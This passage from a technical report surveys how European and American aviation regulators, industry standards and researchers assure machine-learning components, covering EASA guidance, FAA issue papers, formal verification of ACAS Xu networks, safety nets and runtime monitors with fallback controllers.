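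| March 2024 | Concept Paper Issue 2 | Level 2 systems, and more on learning assurance and explainability |
| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | First proposed rules on trustworthy AI |
| June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Level 3 systems and further types of AI |

The Concept Papers are not binding, but EASA has begun applying the first two to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the existing rules do not fully cover. A supplier can therefore seek approval for a learned component before general rules exist.

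NPA 2025-07 would turn the guidance into formal specifications, partly because the EU's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety while allowing more innovation. The proposal covers data-driven AI in general terms. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) described EASA as moving toward such domain-specific requirements in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. That month, EASA gave the Asian and Pacific authorities a list of its recent work, which includes the first proposal but no second one.

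Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) says the proposal also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that under Issue 3, an independent system would take over the human supervisor's role when nobody is watching. The post also reports that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on how critical their task could be. A developer who buys such a model may know little about its training data, so an airline could hardly trace a fault to its source the way the runway camera's supplier could.

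### Whether a safety benefit should lower the assurance level

According to the same blog post, Issue 3 would also let developers claim a "net safety benefit". If they could show that a system made operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take a system below a set minimum. A dedicated EASA board would judge each claim. EASA did not mention the idea when it announced the draft, so the post's details remain unconfirmed.

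There is a good argument for such a rule. In conventional certification, assessors examine what happens when a component fails but give no credit for accidents the component prevents. Suppose vehicles on runways would cause ten accidents over some period without the camera. If the camera prevented four of them but caused one new accident by distracting pilots, the total would be seven. A certification process so demanding that no supplier could afford it would leave the total at ten.

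London reasons similarly about medicine, but aviation normally doesn't let benefits elsewhere offset exceeding the limit on a serious failure. Excluding the most catastrophic failures would keep that principle where it matters most.

But the benefit is itself an estimate. The claim that the camera prevents four accidents depends on how many vehicles it detects, and engineers learn this from the same data and tests that a lower assurance level might make less rigorous. A developer could overestimate the camera's performance and then be allowed to check it less carefully. EASA could avoid this by requiring evidence of the benefit that meets the original assurance level before granting the reduction.

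Trial use could supply some of that evidence. According to the blog post, Issue 3 provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. For example, an airline could record what the camera would have reported on thousands of landings without showing its alerts to the pilots. The recordings would reveal many false alarms but perhaps no missed vehicles, because vehicles on active runways are rare. They also could not show whether the alerts would distract pilots.

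### The industry standard

EASA's objectives define what a developer must show, but companies also need an agreed way to show it. A joint group from EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on standards for AI in aviation since 2019. It is drafting one for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft follows the same W-shaped life cycle and leaves the existing standards for conventional software and hardware unchanged. If both authorities accept it, a supplier could use the same process in Europe and the United States.

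SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the planned scope of the first edition, which would be limited to supervised learning with frozen models, up to level C for aircraft. Developers would still assess each function's hazards as usual, and they could not use the standard for functions assessed at level A or B. The drafting group would address human factors and information security separately.

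For air traffic control, the draft standard's limit is slightly less strict than EASA's. Ground software has its own assurance levels, with 1 the most demanding, and the draft standard goes up to level 2. In Issue 2, EASA said it would not initially accept learned components at level 1 or 2. A company could therefore follow the standard for a level 2 tool, but EASA would still not consider it unless the agency relaxes its limit.

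The standard is late. The group received about 1,800 comments in a first SAE ballot that closed in April 2025, and it then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases should follow by June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried in 2025 that the standard might not be ready in time to support its new rules. If the rules come first, developers will have to negotiate more of the detail project by project.

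### York's safety-case method

ED-324 also draws on AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS covers much the same stages as the W, from safety requirements and data through training and verification to deployment. The main difference is that developers must write down why their evidence is good enough at each stage. Together, these arguments form a safety case for the learned component.

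For the runway camera, a developer following a list of objectives might record that the images cover every condition in the operational design domain. Under AMLAS, the developer would also have to argue that these are the right conditions and that covering them makes a missed vehicle unlikely. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step in the argument, perhaps by pointing out that the conditions leave out vehicles partly hidden by a dip in the runway.

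The approach suits healthcare, where developers already have to argue that the benefit outweighs the remaining risk. Jia, who co-wrote AMLAS, also led the work on the ventilator software. In its safety case, doctors' judgement of the model's clinical factors supports one part and test results support another. An aviation assessor might find this too loose, because two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the argument succeeds. But a checklist can hide the same disagreement if it lets the developer decide how much data counts as complete.

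### Whether the process predicts safe behaviour

A disciplined process would probably have exposed several well-known faults in medical models. Checking whether Zech and colleagues' X-rays were representative would have shown that the pneumonia rate differed widely between hospital systems. Checking the pneumonia records for accuracy would have revealed the heart rates entered as zero. Researchers found both faults by other means, so these examples show that the process could catch such faults but not that it does so reliably.

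Process evidence can also show whether the conditions for a statistical guarantee hold, which a test score cannot show. A reviewer has to know where the images came from, who selected them and how many models the developer tried. If half of the test images are neighbouring frames from the training videos, an error rate of 1 per cent means very little. The need to check these conditions is the best reason to keep the European approach, even if regulators also demand extensive tests of the finished model.

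The process is weakest where the developers' description is incomplete. Suppose the operational design domain for the runway camera lists cars, vans and fire engines but not low baggage trailers. Reviewers could compare the images with the list, find every entry well covered and approve the data. The training and test sets would both lack trailers, so the camera could pass every test and still miss a trailer. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor can use it to check whether an input falls within the declared conditions, but not whether the network's answer is right.

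A good process also gives no failure rate for the network, and it cannot justify the same confidence that the network is free of faults as it can for a short braking program. SAE International and EUROCAE seem to treat the network and the program alike when they say that a deployed model "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. But in the same presentation they equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. The second description is more accurate for a perception network. A camera that misses 1 per cent of vehicles may meet its requirement, but the rest of the aircraft has to be safe when it misses one.

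The most direct test would be whether products that followed the process more closely had fewer failures in service, but there has been little opportunity to run it. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a traffic-detection system that EASA thought it might certify early in 2026. Even a good record from such systems would provide little evidence about levels A and B, since pilots may catch many of the errors before they cause harm.

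The FAA objects that the draft standard emphasises how developers build a model too much and evaluation of the deployed model too little. EASA's approach is less one-sided than this objection suggests, because it also requires performance, generalisation and robustness tests on the trained network, and further checks after installation. The objection is strongest where an assessor accepts a completed activity in place of a result. For example, a signed record that engineers reviewed a million images for completeness shows that they did the review, but the camera may still fail to detect a baggage trailer in operation.

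## The American aviation approach: assuring the finished system case by case

The FAA gives more weight to evidence about the trained model that will fly than to evidence about the steps that produced it. It also prefers to work out what evidence is enough through real projects before writing general rules. EASA began with general objectives and is now applying them to projects.

### The 2024 roadmap

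The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap, as The Air Current reported. The roadmap starts from the agency's existing rules, which require a designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures are mitigated to an acceptable level. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for frozen models and would add new methods only where the existing ones don't work.

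Traditional assurance methods fail mainly at traceability, because a learned model's most detailed requirements are the network's own weights, which nobody can trace to broader requirements. The hardware and code that run the network don't have this problem, so the FAA splits the work in two. Applicants treat the model as a mathematical function and find new ways to show that it is acceptable, then use the traditional methods to assure the hardware and code.

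Applicants should begin with functions whose failure would have minor effects, or with low-risk aircraft. For a small drone, the FAA suggests that level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control, which would be catastrophic on an airliner. Engineers could therefore gain experience with learned flight controls long before passenger aircraft use them.

The American approach deals with frozen models before any that keep learning, and each retrained version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. If a model changes during flight, nobody can examine each version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. In 2024 the FAA expected assurance of such learning to remain a research problem for more than three years. It thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical frozen models within three to five years.

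The FAA also wants people to treat AI as a tool. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because responsibility for the system rests with its designer. The roadmap covers explainability mainly as a research topic, whereas EASA makes it an objective.

### A neural network that recommends a cruising altitude

The FAA settles new certification questions through issue papers, which record a problem on a particular project and the agreed way to resolve it. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this process for Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests to pilots the best altitude, which changes as the aircraft burns fuel and becomes lighter. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that a compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power.

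Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The network only makes recommendations, and a pilot decides whether to follow them, so the function was level D. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a business-aviation conference that the function offered no new capability and was meant to test the route to certification (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

Another advantage of level D is that many of the requirements that cause trouble for neural networks do not apply. For example, DO-178C, the airborne software standard, requires statement coverage only at level C and above. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can therefore meet the level D objectives, despite the conflicts between machine learning and the standard as a whole.

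Collins submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence. It described the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. It explained how Collins collected and selected the training data, and which tools and settings it used. It gave test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

After more than a year of work, the FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The resulting issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. But the FAA did not let Collins assure the network less rigorously just because it was one part of a larger software system. Until there is more experience with learned components, the FAA expects them to meet the same safety benchmarks as equivalent conventional ones.

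The agreement is a narrow regulatory precedent. It settles how Collins may show compliance but does not approve the finished equipment, and neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report such an approval. It also avoids the problem of the missing specification, because engineers could compare the network with the old algorithm on as many cases as they needed.

### Six properties, applied to a helicopter

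In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements. Applicants would write requirements for each property and then show that the installed system meets them.

An Airbus project shows what such evidence might look like. Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight in flight, so operators rely on a cautious sum of the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and load. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the weight at take-off from about 12 seconds of readings such as speed, altitude and engine power. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help engineers judge when to replace worn parts. The team assumed the function would be level C and followed European guidance, but much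 of their evidence fits the FAA's list.

| FAA property | What it covers | Evidence for the weight estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data | Estimates account for 84.9% of the variation in weight (minimum 80%) |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The design requires a check that marks estimates as invalid outside the domain |
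| Expected error | How wrong the model is likely to be when making predictions | Average error is 1.9% of maximum take-off weight (limit 3%) |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | With 99% confidence, average error is below 2% (limit 3.15%) |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Rounding-sized input changes move the output by less than a thousandth of its range |
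| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Training and test data come from Airbus helicopters in service |

For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 10,000 kilograms, the average error would be 190 kilograms, or roughly two passengers with luggage. But with that average, the estimate could be wrong by 2,000 kilograms on one take-off in 50 if it were wrong by about 150 on the others. If the network underestimated the weight by that much, a terrain-warning system might overestimate how fast the helicopter can climb. For this use, a limit on large underestimates would matter more than the average error.

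Data completeness is harder to show. The model uses 14 kinds of reading, and dividing each into just "low" and "high" gives 16,384 combinations, while the test set had 2,110 samples. Many combinations cannot occur in flight, but someone has to work out which ones can.

The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour also leaves a gap, because it covers only outputs outside the operational design domain. If the runway camera misses a baggage trailer in clear daylight, that failure is inside the domain, so it would count only as part of the expected error, where a low average could hide it.

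Valot and colleagues also tested whether the installed network behaved like the trained one, which matters to a regulator interested in the deployed model. They compared outputs for nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. Eight matched exactly. In the ninth, the processor combined a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changed the rounding.

An exact match is not always necessary. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how much difference a requirement can tolerate. For average error, the rule is

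error of installed model ≤ error of trained model + largest difference between their outputs.

The trained weight estimator has an error of 1.9 per cent, and the limit is 3 per cent, so the installed version may differ from the trained one by up to 1.1 percentage points on any test input and still pass. Engineers can then use faster or less precise arithmetic without repeating every check of the model's accuracy.

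### Two networks that read runway signs

The weight estimator produces a number, but a system that interprets camera images has no simple formula behind it. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) argued that such a system could reach level C. They had already made the case for level D, where the system only tells pilots which signs it has detected. At level C, it could trigger a warning or automatic braking if the aircraft was about to pass a holding sign without permission. Autonomous taxiing would require level A or B, which they left for future work.

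Their design runs two different networks on each image. Different people developed them in different programming languages, using pictures from different flight simulators. A conventional safety monitor compares the results and blocks the output if the networks identify different signs or place the sign in positions too far apart. To compare positions, it divides the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. If two equal boxes are offset sideways by half their width, the result is one third, just above the minimum of 0.32. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time.

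Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the models rather than the installed code. They used the two-network design to justify the remaining five, which include traceability and structural coverage, requirements that neural networks usually fail. They reason that nobody needs to trace every weight if a second, different network would catch the first one's mistakes.

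This depends on the networks making different mistakes, which nobody can assume. Even programs written by separate teams have tended to fail on the same inputs. If snow covers a sign, both networks may miss it, and the monitor will detect no disagreement. Blocking a doubtful output isn't always safe either, because a system meant to warn pilots then gives no warning.

The test evidence is also limited. One of the networks achieved perfect average precision on its test images, but all the images came from simulators, and the requirements covered only three airports and distances of 10 to 16 metres. One set of 552 images included 48 with snow. Even a perfect score on 48 independent images would show only that the error rate in snow is probably below about 6 per cent.

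Regulators might reject the design before looking at these results, because Dmitriev and colleagues would develop each network only to level D in a level C system. EASA does not currently accept this kind of reduction for learned components, and the Collins case suggests that the FAA is also cautious about it.

### Approvals and policy since late 2025

The runway-sign system and the weight estimator are research demonstrations. Their developers compared their own work with certification objectives, which is useful preparation, but no authority had to accept the result. Valot and colleagues call their documents a good starting point for certification. The Collins agreement went further because the FAA took part and recorded its position.

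The FAA has sponsored research on another way to assure a finished system. Paul, Prince and colleagues applied a framework called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Developers using the framework argue that their system has three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means that the system does what the specification requires, and innocuity means that anything else the system does is acceptably safe. The FAA considers innocuity the biggest challenge for AI. Tests can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

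In the roadmap, the FAA also planned to draft a policy statement by the end of 2024 asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early, along with a list of technical points to discuss. It planned to issue papers on common uses of machine learning in early 2026, once it had enough experience from individual projects, but gave no date for general advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts of any kind on 28 September 2026, though the agency may already have issued some of the planned documents. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described the guidance from both authorities as under development.

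*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on work from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes designed for AI. It does not conclude that existing methods are enough for critical systems.

Congress may change the issue-paper process. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the process and give expected timelines for certification. The bill is about new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, rather than AI, but some of their makers are also developing learned components. Joby Aviation, for example, uses machine learning in three functions of its autonomous flight system, including obstacle detection, according to one of its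 engineers who spoke at the conference Evans covered.

### What each approach would miss

The FAA complains that the draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasizes process too much, but its own approach also relies on process evidence. Collins told the agency how it had collected its data and trained its network. One of the FAA's six properties is data completeness, which nobody could establish by examining the finished weights.

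The emphasis still matters. Suppose two companies submit runway cameras with identical test results. One tested its camera at airports it had not used for training, while the other tested on other images of its training airports. The first result is much better evidence that the camera will work elsewhere, but the difference appears only in the records of how the companies collected their data. The FAA can ask for those records in an issue paper, whereas European guidance requires them, so the check there does not depend on an official remembering to ask.

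The European approach can require work that adds little. EASA asks developers to quantify how well a network generalises, partly through theoretical analysis. For the cruise-level adviser, comparing millions of its outputs with the old algorithm's would probably be more informative than any theoretical bound. The FAA can adapt its demands to a case like this, which a general standard would have to cover in advance.

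Working case by case can bias the results, because companies choose which projects to bring first. They have good reason to choose easy ones, as Collins did, and a series of easy successes could make the method look more reliable than it is. The FAA will learn much more when an applicant brings a perception system at level C. At levels A and B, neither approach can yet supply enough evidence, because neither a better record of the training process nor a longer list of measured properties provides the missing test hours.

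The immediate problem for manufacturers is satisfying both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification could make learned systems too expensive to introduce, even some that would improve safety. They work for companies that would bear these costs, but the concern is reasonable for a global industry. They recommend that both authorities accept the new joint standard, run certification projects together and use the existing US–EU safety agreement to recognise each other's findings. They also want regulators to publish more detailed issue papers for common uses, so applicants know what to expect.

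Until then, they advise companies to design learned components that can meet the stricter authority's requirements. This is sensible because a company can run more tests on a finished network for the FAA, but it may be unable to reconstruct for EASA how it selected and labelled the training images years earlier.

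## Proving what a trained network does and limiting what it can do

Testing a network whose failure could be catastrophic would take billions of hours. To avoid this, some engineers try to prove that the finished network obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range, or to surround it with simpler software that stops it from doing harm. If either method works, nobody has to explain the network or trust how its developers trained it.

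### A proof small enough to do by hand

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. For a network, the specification usually gives a range of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy for all of them. Suppose a tiny network helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its input x is the distance from the centreline in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. Its output y is the size of the steering correction in degrees. It has two hidden nodes, a and b:

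a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Both nodes are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 degrees while the aircraft is within a metre of the centreline. Testing a thousand values of x would leave infinitely many untested.

The quickest method is to pass the whole range of x through the network, one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, so the attempt fails, even though the network's actual output never exceeds 1.5. The calculation allows a and b to equal 1 together, which can't happen because a is positive only to the right of the centreline and b only to the left.

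Splitting the problem into cases removes the error.

| Case | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, so at most 1 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | −x | −x, so at most 1 |

The two cases cover every input, which proves that y never exceeds 1. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.8, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9, which they could check by running the network.

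Each node that could be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 such nodes could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most cases early, but no known method guarantees that they will. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all of them.

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two straight lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The lines are rarely this exact in a larger network, so modern tools calculate them first and split only the nodes that leave the bound too loose.

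### Collision-avoidance tables that did not fit the aircraft

The best-known use of these methods began with a memory problem in ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that large airliners must carry to warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them how to avoid it. ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table. Its designers model encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities. A computer then scores every action in every situation, and the system recommends the action with the best score.

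*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. The table of turning advice for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, is still over 2 gigabytes after engineers made it about 180 times smaller, but a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. An early prototype used 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It took five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scored five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

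Engineers have the correct answers here because they have the table, but the networks also give answers for situations between its entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that this could not rule out a bad answer in a situation between those tested.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues adapted the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Because ReLUs are not linear, the adapted program, Reluplex, temporarily allows a node's output to be inconsistent with its input and then repairs the mismatch. It splits a node into its on and off cases only after five repairs. They often found that after splitting about a tenth of the nodes, tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

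For each property, Reluplex searched for an input that would violate it. If the program could show that no such input existed, it had proved the property. The table gives shortened versions of seven of the ten properties the team tested.

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
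| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead (two properties): never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample |

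Reluplex proved the other three properties for one network each. The counterexample in the last row is an input for which the network's output did not match the table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

By contrast, the team decided that the behaviour in the 35 counterexamples was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after recommending a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The team's rule was stricter than they wanted, and only people who understood collision avoidance could decide whether to change the rule or the network.

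Proving these properties was slow. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total, and one property left out of the table took 50 hours for a single network. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledge that, because of them, they could not guarantee correct results.

All ten properties concern one piece of advice at a time, so they do not show that an aircraft that keeps following the advice will avoid a collision. To find that out, researchers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this by working backwards from unsafe situations, and reached the conclusion in its title. Christensen and colleagues report that other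 researchers have proved closed-loop avoidance for simplified, open-source versions of the system. A network can therefore satisfy a list of sensible properties and still be dangerous over a whole encounter, and someone has to think of the right property before a solver can check it.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues used had 50,176 pixels each. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that formal methods could handle either few nodes or few changing inputs. Proofs can also take longer when the inputs vary over a wider range. Around one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when every input could change by up to 0.01 on the network's scale, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

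Researchers have compared their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams entered that year and faced 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones. The 2026 ranking lists 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), explains that a tool has to prove each property or find a counterexample before time runs out. For example, a set of 100 problems could allow at most 3.6 minutes for each.

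The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds like those in the taxiway example. It adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, splits the problem into cases when necessary, and runs its calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. It can process image networks and transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Another entrant attempted the ACAS Xu networks, several image classifiers and a vision transformer, so the field has moved well beyond networks with 300 nodes. But the competition's standard example of a problem is whether small changes to one image can change its label, which is a much narrower question than whether a classifier is right. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

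The organisers also have to check the tools, but they usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a false proof, but the judges will only notice a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Rounding makes even this check difficult. Suppose the required limit is y ≤ 1 and a tool finds an input for which the computer calculates y = 1.00003. The true value might be exactly 1. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by up to a small tolerance, so the judges could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the stated range, and the organisers ran it on one fixed version of the software. If the output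 came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool got its points, but the result did not count against tools that reported a proof.

The same problem would affect an aircraft, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the installed processor rounds its results. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

### Safety nets

Even after engineers prove selected properties of a network, it can still give a wrong answer that none of those properties covers. When engineers have the full table of correct answers, they can do better with a safety net, which combines the network with a stored list of its mistakes.

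In one method, developers train a network on every entry in a table of correct advice for aircraft. They then run the network on every entry again and store each input it gets wrong, with the correct advice, in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the software checks the small table first and uses the network only if the current input is not there. The combined system therefore matches the original table on every entry even if the network is poor, but a poorer network needs a larger table of corrections.

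Contrary to the usual rules of machine learning, the network is meant to memorise its training data, and Christensen and colleagues tested it on the same data, because the table contains every input the network will ever receive.

A team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. HCAS recommends turns, and VCAS recommends climbs and descents. The results, published in August 2026, come from the best of several network designs.

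| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

These percentages imply about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Both systems would fit in a flight management computer's 512 megabytes of memory, while the team estimates that a version using only tables would need at least 4 gibibytes. They also estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would reduce VCAS to about 20 mebibytes. On a workstation, answers took an average of less than 50 millionths of a second, and the system needs one answer per second.

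Christensen and colleagues say the design meets EASA's objective on generalisation because the gap between training and use is zero. This is true only for the points in the table. Real aircraft can be anywhere, so the software rounds each situation to the nearest point. Suppose an intruder is 44,500 feet away at a bearing of 13 degrees. The nearest values in the HCAS table are 48,000 feet and 9 degrees. The safety net will give exactly the right advice for an aircraft at that point, but the real intruder is 3,500 feet closer and about 3,100 feet to one side.

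When an input falls between table entries, the original table-based systems interpolate by blending the scores of neighbouring entries. Near the boundary between "weak left" and "strong left", rounding the input to a table point could produce different advice from blending. The promise of 100 per cent correct outputs therefore means agreement with the table at the rounded point, which is weaker than agreement with the original system everywhere.

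The DLR team describes an earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues that covered continuous regions. Damour's team divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network's advice was consistent with the table everywhere inside each box. If they could not prove this for a box, they put its table entries into the safety net. This gives a stronger guarantee, but the study covered only one moment in the encounter and one fixed speed for each aircraft. The DLR team leaves extending its own guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

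HCAS is also much simpler than the real system. It assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the industry standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from zero to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in theirs, and they warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified product. A safety net also copies any mistake in the original table, so engineers still have to show that the table's advice is safe.

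### A monitor and a fallback controller

Most learned controllers are not based on a complete table. Engineers can still put a runtime monitor between such a controller and the machine, and add a simple fallback controller that they have verified by conventional means. The learned controller operates the machine, and the monitor switches control to the fallback when continuing would be unsafe.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of an uncrewed aircraft as it taxis towards a line it must not cross. The fallback simply brakes. A careless designer might switch when the remaining distance equals the braking distance, but this would be too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the learned controller might accelerate until the next check. The monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only if

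vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d,

where d is the distance to the line, v is the current speed, T is the time between checks, a is the strongest possible acceleration and b is the braking that the fallback can rely on. The first two terms give the distance covered before the next check in the worst case, and the last gives the braking distance from the speed reached by then.

With v = 10 metres per second, T = 0.5 seconds, and a = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the left side is about 32.7 metres, while the braking distance at the current speed is 25 metres. If the monitor still left the learned controller in charge 26 metres from the line, the aircraft could travel 5.1 metres before the next check. The fallback would then need 27.6 metres to stop but have only 20.9.

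The safety proof covers one interval between checks at a time. If the condition holds at one check, the aircraft will reach the next with enough room to stop. There, either the condition holds again or the fallback takes over and stops the aircraft in time. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller could be an opaque network, and its developers could even let it keep learning.

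Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a logic for writing and proving such claims. In the formula

P → [α]Q,

α is a program that includes both the controller's decisions and the physical motion. The formula means that if P is true at the start, Q will be true after every possible run of α. For the taxiing aircraft, P is the switching condition and Q is "the aircraft has not crossed the line". The logic also allows α to leave a choice open, so engineers can represent the learned controller as "any acceleration up to a" and prove that every choice is safe.

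Such a proof applies to a model of the aircraft. If ice halves the braking, the model's value of b is wrong and the aircraft may cross the line. Platzer's group developed ModelPlex, a tool that generates provably correct monitors, to carry the guarantee over from the model to the real machine. A monitor that detects weaker braking than the model assumed can trigger an early stop, but it can't prevent the aircraft from crossing if the ice begins just before the line.

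This method also depends on having a safe state to fall back to. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight cannot, so the fallback controller must be able to fly and eventually land it. If engineers assume very weak brakes or very long delays, the fallback controller will take over so often that the learned controller adds little.

### A learned insulin controller within fixed limits

An automated insulin pump presents a harder version of the braking problem, because the fallback can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what the patient has already received. The monitor therefore has to limit each dose before the pump delivers it. In a much simplified version, the largest safe dose is

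u = (G − 70)/S − I,

where G is the glucose reading, S is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and I is the insulin still active in the body. The lower limit of 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is a common threshold for low blood sugar.

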